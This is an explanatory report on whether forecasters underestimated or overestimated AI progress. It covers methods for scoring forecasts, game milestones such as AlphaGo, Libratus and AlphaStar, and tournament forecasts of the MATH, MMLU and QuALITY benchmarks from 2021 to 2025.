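# Which AI advances forecasters underestimated and which they overestimated

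## How a forecast about AI is scored as too slow or too fast

Researchers, company heads and amateur forecasters have published thousands of predictions about artificial intelligence (AI). Some are about what a system will be able to do, such as win a board game or pass a mathematics exam, and others are about its effects, such as how many taxis will drive themselves or how much AI companies will earn. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to ask whether people tended to expect too much or too little.

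A common view is that forecasters underestimated progress on games, language, mathematics and coding tests, where AI systems did better or reached milestones sooner than expected, and overestimated driverless cars, robots and AI systems that do paid work, which came later or worked less well.

This claim, which this report calls the asymmetry, is a hypothesis, and even people who lean towards it have doubts. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found a pattern of this kind in one set of forecasts but listed several problems with that interpretation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar but sharper claim that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect powerful AI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis of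 a survey of 421 people, largely agrees with Patel but notes an exception. Respondents underestimated revenue, which is clearly a real-world outcome. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that later revenue forecasts were also too low.

### Where the forecasts come from

The evidence comes from four kinds of forecast, which differ in how much they reveal about what the forecaster believed.

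In a tournament, participants answer the same list of questions, often for prizes, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. A much-cited example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Some were domain experts, and the others were superforecasters, chosen for their measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitics. By the time of that analysis, the organisers had resolved only 38 of the 172 questions, meaning they had settled them by a stated rule.

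An expert survey collects answers, often dates, from many specialists at once, usually without offering prizes. Katja Grace led a 2016 survey of AI researchers that covered 32 milestones. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, respondents either named the years by which each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, or gave the chance that it would happen by fixed dates.

Anyone can post a probability on a prediction platform and revise it until the question closes. Metaculus, the source of much of the record on AI forecasts, pools these probabilities into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It also publishes a second figure that gives more weight to people with good track records. The pooled forecast changes over time, so an analyst has to choose which moment to grade. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, graded the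 forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. Prieto graded the forecast at closing time. Forecasters have more news by then, so the two analyses grade slightly different things.

The fourth kind is the public statement with a deadline: an executive or a scientist says that something will happen by a certain year, normally without a probability. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades such statements as hit or missed and leaves the open ones out of its count. This is the crudest evidence of the four, and it is lopsided. Someone who says that a thing will happen by 2025 scores a hit whether it happens in 2025 or in 2019. A statement of that form can turn out too fast but has almost no way of turning out too slow. (A claim that something is at least ten years off has the opposite problem.)

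### The direction of a single error

Numerical forecasts are the easiest to grade. A careful forecaster gives a range of possible values and a probability for each part of it. The median is the value with half the probability on either side. The forecast is an underprediction if AI does better than the median and an overprediction if it does worse. A forecast of a date is an underprediction if the event happens before the median year and an overprediction if it happens after.

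Analysts use the outcome percentile to measure how surprised the forecaster should be, which the median alone does not show. It is the share of the forecaster's probability that lay below the actual value. Statisticians call it the probability integral transform.

Suppose a forecaster predicts the best score that any AI system will reach on a mathematics test by the end of next year. The median forecast is 40%, and the 90% interval runs from 25% to 60%, with a 5% chance of a score below 25% and a 5% chance of one above 60%. The best system then scores 75%.

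The outcome is 35 points above the median, so this is an underprediction. It is also above the top of the interval, so the outcome percentile is higher than 0.95. How much higher depends on the shape of the distribution. If the upper half follows a bell curve, the 20 points between the median and the top of the interval are 1.645 standard deviations, which makes one standard deviation about 12 points. The outcome is then nearly three standard deviations above the median, at an outcome percentile of about 0.998, which means the forecaster gave a score this high roughly one chance in 500.

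A score of 45% would also have been an underprediction, but its outcome percentile would have been about 0.66, and good forecasters often miss by that much. The width of the interval matters just as much. If the forecaster had kept the median of 40% but put the top of the interval at 95%, the same score of 75% would have had an outcome percentile of about 0.85, which is surprising but not strong evidence of a bad forecast. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) graded two of his own benchmark forecasts and found one result at his 41st percentile, a slight overprediction, and the other at his 66th, a somewhat larger underprediction.

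On some scales, lower numbers mean more progress. A language model with lower perplexity, for instance, predicts text better. Prieto reversed such scales before grading, so that a high outcome percentile always meant more AI progress than the forecaster expected. Dates must also be reversed, since an earlier date means faster progress. The outcome percentile of a date forecast is the share of probability the forecaster put on dates later than the actual one.

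Questions that ask when an event will happen can also make forecasts look too slow. An event that has not happened yet has no date to compare with the forecast, so the first questions to resolve are mostly those where AI moved quickly. Of Dillon's 41 date questions, seven had resolved, six of them early, which looks like strong underprediction. To correct for this, Dillon compared the events that had happened with those that forecasters had expected by then, across all 41 questions. Of the five events that forecasters had given at least a 75% chance of happening by then, only two had happened. After the correction, the results leaned slightly towards overprediction.

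Forecasts written as a story rather than as probabilities have no percentile. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of rapid AI progress with a pace multiplier, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. They first estimated about 0.65 and later about 0.75. A figure below 1 means that events moved more slowly than in the scenario, but it doesn't strictly mean that they overpredicted, because, as Todd points out, the scenario described their single most likely course of events, and their median forecasts were later.

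Yes/no events are harder to score because a single outcome is weak evidence. If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been right, since three in ten such events should happen. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, can only be measured over many forecasts. The simplest way to check whether forecasters expected too many events or too few is to add up their probabilities, which gives the expected number of events, and compare that with the number that happened. Dillon did this for 41 questions about whether some development would occur by a given date. The middle forecasts added up to about 17.5 events, and 11 happened, which suggests overprediction.

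The Brier score, the best-known measure for such forecasts, doesn't show whether a forecast was too slow or too fast. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25, and one who picks probabilities at random gets 0.33 on average. If one forecaster gives 80% to an AI advance that never happens and another gives 20% to an advance that does, both score 0.64, even though the first expected too much and the second too little. A report that forecasters scored badly on AI questions is therefore not evidence that they underestimated or overestimated the advances.

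### Testing a set of forecasts for bias

A set of forecasts allows a cleaner test. If a forecaster is well calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the forecaster's probability, a tenth in the next, and so on, which means the outcome percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) show in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that an even spread has a variance of 1/12, and therefore a standard deviation of about 0.289.

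A calibrated forecaster's percentiles should average close to 0.5. For 20 independent forecasts, the standard error of that average is 0.289 divided by the square root of 20, or about 0.065, so the average would fall between 0.37 and 0.63 about 95% of the time. An average of 0.7 would be about three standard errors too high and a fairly clear sign of underprediction, and 0.3 would be an equally clear sign of overprediction.

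The average can still hide large errors. Ten outcomes at the 1st percentile and ten at the 99th average exactly 0.5, although the forecaster was badly wrong 20 times. A histogram of all the percentiles shows these errors. According to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022), bias usually makes the histogram slope to one side, a U shape means that the forecaster's intervals were too narrow, and a hump in the middle means that they were too wide. Intervals that are too narrow are common in AI forecasting, and they produce large misses in both directions. Someone who wants to show that forecasters underestimated some advances and overestimated others can therefore always find striking examples of both among forecasts that are merely overconfident.

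A more serious difficulty is that AI questions are not independent the way 20 coin tosses are. One new model can raise the record on a mathematics test, a coding test and a general-knowledge test in the same week, and forecasters who did not see that model coming will be wrong on all three. Epoch AI notes that scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. Other shocks can also cause several wrong forecasts at once. In the comments on *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto traced the biggest misses on computing-power questions to a single spike in the price of graphics chips, which probably came from pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

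Suppose, for illustration, that every pair among the 20 outcome percentiles has a correlation of 0.3. The standard error of the average then rises from 0.065 to about 0.17, and the 20 forecasts carry about as much information as three independent ones. An average of 0.7 is then little more than one standard error from 0.5, instead of about three. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests in most applied settings for this reason. Dillon gave a similar warning about the result that 11 events occurred when 17.5 were expected. The chance of so few would have been about 2.5% if the questions were independent, but they were not, so the true chance was higher and the evidence weaker.

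The analyst's choices are another source of error. There are many reasonable ways to score a set of forecasts, and an analyst who already knows the results can usually find one that gives the answer they wanted. Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* recommends choosing the method before any data come in. Most of the analyses that bear on the asymmetry were done after the results were known.

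### Four things a question may ask about

Prieto's analysis also shows why pooling all the questions is a mistake. The outcome percentiles in that tournament showed no sign of bias overall, but when Prieto sorted the questions by subject, some groups leaned one way and some the other. The asymmetry is a claim about a difference between groups, so any test of it depends on how the questions are grouped. Four kinds of outcome are worth separating, and reading medical scans can provide examples of all four.

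A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a program might be scored on the share of 1,000 stored X-rays it labels correctly. A demonstration is a single performance under arranged conditions, such as a match between the program and a panel of doctors at reading scans. Deployment is regular use by people who pay for the system or depend on it, as when hospitals run the program on every patient. Real-world impact is a measured effect outside any test, such as fewer missed tumours, lower costs, or a change in the number of radiologists hospitals employ.

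A system can succeed at one of these and fail at the next, and forecasts often mix them. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning (the method behind most modern AI) would outperform them within five years. A benchmark or demonstration could settle his prediction about performance, but his advice was about jobs. AI Forecast Ledger grades the statement by whether demand for radiologists or their numbers fell, which is a test of real-world impact. This is defensible because the advice made no sense unless the jobs were going to disappear, but a grader who looked only at test scores might have reached a different verdict.

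Some questions fit none of the four. Prieto compared benchmark questions with questions about computing power, counts of research papers and economic indicators such as technology companies' share prices, but doubted that all of these other questions had much to do with AI progress. The computing questions, for example, included the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Hardly any of the non-benchmark questions asked about practical use, so overprediction on them is weak evidence that forecasters expect too much of AI in practice.

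## Forecasts for Go, poker, StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy

In one of the earliest forecasts about AI and games, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Near the end of Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast, David Levy, then the chess champion of Scotland, bet two leading AI researchers £500 that he would not lose a match to a computer by 1978. Levy describes the bet in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*. He won it and another covering the next five years, and later predicted that a program would first win a match against a reigning champion in 1997.

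### Go

Levy, a careful forecaster, had long said that a program would reach world-champion level at Go around 2035. AlphaGo, built by Google's London company DeepMind, did so about 19 years earlier, in March 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest living players, by four games to one.

In 1997, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, said it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat the best human Go players, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Deccan Herald. It took 19 years. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong Go program Crazy Stone, told Wired that it would take maybe ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also estimated about a decade, assuming that programs would keep gaining one amateur rank a year. Both estimates were about eight years too long.

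The disappointments of computer chess may have made people cautious about Go. At a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary in 2012, a moderator asked a hall full of eminent computer scientists when a computer would win at Go. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, answered first and recalled that almost everyone at a chess event around 1980 had been too optimistic. Only one person in the hall then chose less than ten years. (The moderator counted down from 90 years, and some of the audience may have misunderstood what a raised hand meant.)

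In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program ratings and found that programs would overtake the best humans in about four years, which was slightly too early. Progress in Go therefore did not surprise everyone, although *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, describes a win over a professional as "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away".

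Go looked hard because it had too many possible continuations to search fully and because nobody could write a good formula for scoring a position. The first player has 361 possible moves, against 20 in chess. Chess programs face a smaller version of the search problem, so they look some way ahead and score the position they reach with a formula. Strong Go players say that one side has "better shape" but, as Levy notes, they cannot explain or quantify what they mean. According to University of Alberta lecture slides (2017), search was already quite strong just before AlphaGo, but programmers considered it hopeless to encode the knowledge needed to evaluate a position.

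AlphaGo learned this knowledge instead. Its policy network proposes a few plausible moves, and its value network estimates who is likely to win from a given position. DeepMind trained both networks on human games and then on games that the program played against itself. During a game, AlphaGo searches mainly through the plausible moves and uses the value network to evaluate the positions they lead to. Levy's forecast of 2035 wrongly assumed that programmers would have to get the knowledge from human experts.

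Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on 22 December 2015. AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 that October, but DeepMind did not announce the result until late January. The forecast rose from 30% before the news to 90% after it, according to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), which takes the 30% as a sign that these forecasters were nearly as surprised as everyone else. That seems harsh, because the question covered a single year, and a 30% chance every year implies a median wait of only about two years. A forecaster who thought the win was a decade away should have given a probability much lower than 30%.

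The Fan Hui match left people divided about whether AlphaGo would beat Lee Sedol. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved checkers, said he would bet on the human, though he thought a program might win within a year or two. Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation put the odds at 50–50. According to *Game over?* (2016), Lee Sedol told reporters he was confident of winning "at least this time". Forecasters on the public platforms did better, giving AlphaGo about a 65% chance on the eve of the match. The 98% shown on Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) is the closing figure, from after AlphaGo had won the first two games. By then forecasters may have become slightly too confident in AlphaGo. In Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three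 games remaining?*, they gave Lee Sedol a 25% chance, and he won the fourth game.

### Poker

Poker is hard for a different reason. The opponent's cards are hidden, so a program cannot simply search ahead from the current position. Good play also includes bluffing, so the program has to work out how often to take each action rather than find a single best one.

The method that worked, counterfactual regret minimization, has a program play against itself. At each decision, the program calculates how much more it would have won, on average, by choosing each of the other actions. It adds up these differences, called regrets, over many rounds. In the next round it skips actions with negative totals and plays the others in proportion to their totals. If the totals are −2 for folding, 1 for calling and 3 for raising, it calls a quarter of the time and raises three quarters of the time. In a two-player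 game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of the strategies from all rounds approaches an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run.

Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, used this method in January 2017 against four leading professionals at two-player Texas hold 'em with no limit on bets. Professionals had beaten its predecessor, Claudico, in 2015. Carnegie Mellon and *In Latest Man Vs. Machine Battle, the Machine is Winning* (Darrow, 2017) both report that betting sites offered between 4-to-1 and 5-to-1 against Libratus, which implies that it had about a 17% to 20% chance of winning. Libratus won by more than 1.7 million virtual dollars (*How an AI took down four world-class poker pros*, 2017). The match ran to 120,000 hands, so the result owed little to lucky cards. The implied chance was too low, although an event with a one-in-five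 chance is not very surprising.

Early in 2016, Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* named ten-player no-limit poker as the last game in which people would stay ahead for a while. With more than two players, the method no longer guarantees an unbeatable strategy. But Pluribus, a successor to Libratus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019.

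### What AI researchers expected after AlphaGo

AI researchers got the date of that poker result right. In Katja Grace's survey, held a few months after the Lee Sedol match, the median respondent thought that within three years an AI could play well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The survey had several other questions about games. The 2016 medians in the table come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that graded the forecasts in February 2023. The table also includes medians from a 2022 repeat of the survey, as reported in Asterisk.

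| Task | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Status in early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3 years (2019) | 2027 | Done in 2019 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 4 years (2020) | 2024 | Not done |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 5 years (2021) | 2025 | Not done, on a strict reading |
| Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of training | 5 years (2021) | 2027 | Not done |
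| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 8.5 years (about 2025) | 2032 | Not done |
| Play a randomly chosen computer game as well as a novice after under ten minutes | 10 years (2026) | 2032 | Not done |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 10 years (2026) | 2031 | Done in 2022 |

Of the four tasks with a median date before 2023, one arrived on time and three were late. Rethink Priorities concluded that, compared with the researchers' forecasts, AI had moved faster in writing text and code and slower in games and robotics. This fits poorly with the asymmetry, which puts games among the advances people underestimated. The only game task in the table that came early was explaining moves, which is closer to a language task. The evidence for even that task was thin. Rethink Priorities' analyst had ChatGPT explain its Scrabble moves and describe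 an imagined session of an Atari game.

The timing of the survey may explain some of this. Respondents answered in mid-2016, just after AlphaGo's win, and could reasonably have expected AI to win at other games soon. The forecasts that underestimated progress in Go were all made before that win.

Angry Birds was the researchers' worst miss. In this mobile game, the player fires birds from a catapult at pigs sheltering in flimsy structures. Respondents gave a 90% chance that a program could beat the best players within six years. As of 2023 none had, and Asterisk found that this was the only task on the list to fall outside the researchers' range. The game is harder than it looks, because a program has to predict how a pile of blocks will collapse, and a poor first shot can spoil the level. But the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could choose to do it and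 succeed within a year. The programs that enter the annual Angry Birds competition have mostly come from small university teams, so the miss may reflect where the large labs spent their effort more than the difficulty of the game.

### StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy

StarCraft II is a real-time war game. Each player controls many units at once, sees only the parts of the map near them, and makes thousands of decisions whose effects may not appear for many minutes. In January 2017 the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gave a 50% chance that an AI would beat a professional by the end of 2018 (Brundage 2018, *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*). DeepMind's AlphaStar did so in December 2018, winning 5–0 against each of two professionals.

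AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games and then trained in a league of copies of itself, some of which were trained to find weaknesses in the others. The terms of the 2018 matches favoured AlphaStar, which played only one of the game's three factions, on one map, and could see everything its units saw without moving a camera. When DeepMind made a version use the camera, one of the same professionals beat it. A later version that used the camera and played all three factions ranked above 99.8% of active players in 2019.

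Whether the survey's StarCraft forecast was too fast depends on what counts as beating "the best" players. Rethink Priorities first marked the task as done because AlphaStar beat professionals more than half the time. It then reversed that verdict because AlphaStar had not clearly surpassed the very best players. AlphaStar won only two thirds of its games against the champion Serral, who played under heavy restrictions. It therefore fulfilled Brundage's forecast but not the survey's.

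Dota 2 has similar difficulties and adds teamwork, with five players on each side. In June 2018 OpenAI said that it aimed to beat a top professional team that August at The International, the game's main championship. Its system, OpenAI Five, lost both of its matches there. In April 2019, eight months after the target date, it beat OG, the reigning champions, 2–0. The target was too optimistic, though a company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast, and OpenAI had warned that it might fail. OpenAI Five learned by reinforcement, in which training makes actions that lead to good results more likely, over about 45,000 years' worth of games against itself. Unlike AlphaGo, it did not search ahead. The match against OG used only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes, or playable characters. This limit matters because choosing heroes that work well together, and against the other team's, is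 a large part of the game.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing binds them to their promises. Self-play alone works badly here, because a program trained only against copies of itself can develop habits that human players don't share or understand. Meta's Cicero, announced in November 2022, combined a language model with a planner. The planner used the board and the conversation so far to predict what the other players would do, and chose Cicero's moves. The language model then wrote messages consistent with that plan. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

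Dated forecasts for Diplomacy from before Cicero are hard to find. Without one, we can't measure a forecasting error, even though people often list Diplomacy among AI's surprises. Cicero also fell short of beating the world's best, since it played whoever had joined the league, and the games used short negotiation rounds.

### Practice and general skill

The Go match had none of these restrictions, so AlphaGo's win was the event that most forecasters had in mind. Some of them, though, had expected that a program would need something closer to human intelligence to win. The 1997 New York Times article had described a defeat of the human Go champion as a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming "as good as the real thing". In a 2016 article, its author no longer thought so. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained in the later article that AlphaGo needed millions of examples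 where people seem to need a few, and could not transfer what it had learned even to a version of Go with different rules. The forecasts were too slow partly because people wrongly thought that Go required a general kind of intuition.

The survey's separate Go question is about efficient learning and limits a program to about 50,000 training games, roughly as many as a top player has played. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* notes that AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in 2017, and that DeepMind revealed a version trained only by self-play later that year. An early form of that version played 4.9 million games in three days, nearly 100 times the survey's limit. Respondents in 2022 expected AI to achieve the efficient version of the task in 2032, later than respondents in 2016 had expected.

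A program with superhuman average strength can also fail badly. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mainly by getting KataGo to let a large group of stones be surrounded, even though amateurs could beat the attacking program. One of the researchers, a good amateur, learned the method and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games. A forecast that AI will beat the best players is about average strength, so it can come true long before the program can withstand opponents who look for its weaknesses.

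All the winning programs had the large advantage of nearly unlimited practice. Developers can run a game far faster than people play it, on thousands of machines at once. The rules are exact, the score shows how well the program did, and losing does no harm. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, suggests that forecasters should judge a task partly by how much training data exists and how many resources it takes to get a reward signal, which shows whether an attempt succeeded. By that standard, Go was a much easier target than its reputation suggested.

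Whether Brundage's forecast for old Atari video games was accurate depends on how much practice the systems are allowed. By extending past trends, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2017 the best system's median score across the games would be between 300% and 500% of a professional tester's. A system called Ape-X reached 434%, within that range, but it used far more computing power than earlier systems. The best result with resources similar to those of the 2016 systems was 223%, so the forecast was too optimistic as a prediction of how quickly learning methods would improve.

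A simulator is not enough for AI to master a game that gives little feedback. Brundage gave a 70% chance that AI would clearly surpass human scores on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in 2017, and no system reliably did. The player has to complete a long series of jumps and climbs before scoring anything, so a program that starts by acting at random can practise for a long time and learn almost nothing.

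General-purpose language models lack this advantage when they play a game they have not trained on. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, but it relied on software that read data from the game's memory and gave the model a map. At the start of 2026, such models probably could not play Pokémon, or a video game of similar difficulty, as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training or this kind of help. The 2016 researchers' median date for an AI that could pick up any computer game in ten minutes and play it as well as a human beginner was 2026.

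## Tournament forecasts of language and mathematics benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

Two tournaments in 2021 and 2022 collected forecasts of benchmark scores as full probability distributions. These can be checked more closely than most forecasts about games, which gave only a date or a single probability. Much of the case that people underestimated AI comes from the tournaments' questions about three tests for language models.

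### What the tests contain

MATH consists of problems from competitions for strong high-school students. A problem in this style might ask how many divisors of 360 are multiples of 12 (the answer is 8). The model has to produce the answer itself, so guessing almost never works. According to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%, and the best model scored about 7% when the test appeared in early 2021. The test's creators found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. They concluded that, if this continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms, not just bigger models.

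MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many of them from practice papers for school, university and professional exams. The questions cover topics as different as rules of contract law and the nerves that control particular muscles. Random guessing scores about 25%. The language model GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and someone with expert knowledge of every subject would score about 90%.

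QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about texts of several thousand words, often short stories. The question writers tried to write questions that people could not answer by skimming. For example, a question might ask why a character lied in an early scene when the reason becomes clear only near the end.

### The Hypermind contest of 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose research group helped create MATH, commissioned the earlier tournament. It ran in August and September 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Contestants predicted the best published score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, or about $80 for each of the 60 to 70 contestants, which is $20 per question.

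The contest covered MATH, MMLU and two vision tests. In Something Something v2, a model identifies the action in short videos of people handling objects. The other test measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Robust accuracy is the share of photographs that a model still labels correctly after an attacker slightly changes the pixels to cause errors. The changes are usually too small for a person to notice.

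| Benchmark | Crowd forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

Both language results were above the crowd's 90% intervals. On MATH, the crowd had forecast 52% for June 2025, and models nearly reached that score three years early. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was bold, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers expected less than he did. There is little direct evidence of what researchers expected, though. Planned Obsolescence looked for other advance predictions by researchers and found none.

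The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on a large amount of mathematical and scientific text. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. Until then the record had been about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have counted as too high. The crowd would still have underestimated progress, since it did not expect a score like Minerva's for another three years, but the example shows how much the outcome on a single resolution date can depend on one company's publication schedule.

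The contest's small prizes and restrictive interface can't explain most of the MATH error. Hypermind's interface limited how widely people could spread their probability on some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part and later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, thought that a freer interface might have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but that the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and a particular interest in AI. Without the interface's limits, Samotsvety still gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% in 2026. Minerva reached 50.3% in 2022.

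Minerva's methods explain more of it. Google kept the equations in the web pages it trained on, which earlier data collectors had often removed. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). It also solved each problem many times and submitted the most common answer, which works because correct solutions reach the same answer while wrong ones tend to reach different answers. Choosing the most common answer added almost 17 points. The largest version of Minerva scored only 7 points higher than the next largest, despite being nearly nine times the size. The paper that introduced MATH was right that bigger models would not be enough, but forecasters underestimated how soon researchers would find better methods and combine them.

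Robust accuracy was the only one of the four benchmarks to come in below the forecast, and the only one that measured whether a system keeps working when someone tries to break it. The result fits the idea that people expect AI to be more dependable than it is, but the evidence is weak because the result was less than 4 points below the forecast and well within the range forecasters considered possible.

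### The 2022 forecasts for June 2023

After these results, Steinhardt decided to publish his own forecasts. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) explains how he and his research group made them in a one-hour meeting that July.

For MATH, they began with ways to improve on Minerva. A better method than majority voting might add 8 points, more training about 5, and better prompting 3 to 5. Steinhardt expected such gains to total about 21 points if a large company tried, for a score of 71%. The group also looked at the trend in MATH scores, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021 and would reach 85.1% by June 2023 at that rate. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early jump, so Steinhardt guessed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of the earlier pace, which also gave 71%. He allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress, then raised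 his median to 73%, partly because forecasters on Metaculus expected 74%.

Steinhardt noticed that two existing models had different strengths on MMLU. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the overall record of 67.5%, but Minerva scored about 20 points higher on the 19 science and mathematics subjects. Using the better model for each subject would have given 74.2% without any new research, yet the Hypermind median forecast for the following June was only 72.5%. Steinhardt's own median forecast was 82%.

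The best score on MATH in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th percentile of his forecast. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. Both he and the crowd were far closer than anyone had been a year earlier. In 2025, the best score on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test, was 40.7%, and respondents to the survey that Epoch AI analysed had forecast 40%.

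The Hypermind crowd closed its forecasts a month after Steinhardt published his but did not improve on MMLU, where the result was again far outside its range. On MATH it did well, with a median of 64.1% in July and a narrow distribution that included the result. The evidence that the bias shrank therefore covers only Steinhardt and Metaculus, and for Steinhardt it consists of two questions. He had deliberately raised his forecasts because his earlier ones were too low. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) opened on 4 July, four days after Google published Minerva, so its crowd had the advantage of starting when the biggest surprise was already public.

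The verdict also depended on which results the rules allowed. The 69.6% came from an OpenAI project that also trained a separate model to check solutions. Using the checker to choose among answers added about 10 points, but its training data broke the contest's rules. Counting the resulting score of about 80%, near the 68th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, would have turned his slight overprediction on MATH into an underprediction. By August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code had reached 84.3%. Commenters on *AI forecasting two years in* disagreed about whether this result should count towards later questions, since a short program can solve some competition problems by trying every possibility.

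Some of the apparent underestimation also came from a lack of inside information. Forecasters without it had to guess what laboratories had already achieved as well as what they would achieve next. One commenter who had taken part in both tournaments did not forecast on the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

Even the Metaculus crowd underestimated longer-term progress on MATH. In July 2022, its median forecast for June 2025 was 88%. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked for the best result before 2025, and the answer was 94.8%.

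### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The second tournament, usually called the XPT, was mainly about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 to find out whether people who disagreed about long-term risks could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-term questions helps identify whose long-term views to trust. The questions about AI benchmarks were among the short-term ones.

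About half of the participants were superforecasters and half were domain experts. They first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in separate superforecaster and expert teams. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate, after which everyone forecast again. Forecasts closed on 31 October, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers rewarded accuracy and explanations that helped others forecast better. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* put the dropout rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, so the experts who finished may not have been typical of their fields.

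Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that debates between superforecasters and experts had little effect on either group's views of existential risk. Published results seem to have had more influence on the benchmark forecasts. At first, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, apparently because they had not heard that Minerva had just reached 50.3%. The AI experts seem to have known, and their forecasts were much higher from the start. The superforecasters had raised theirs by the final stage. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

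The final forecasts were still too low. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group gave to the results that occurred:

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

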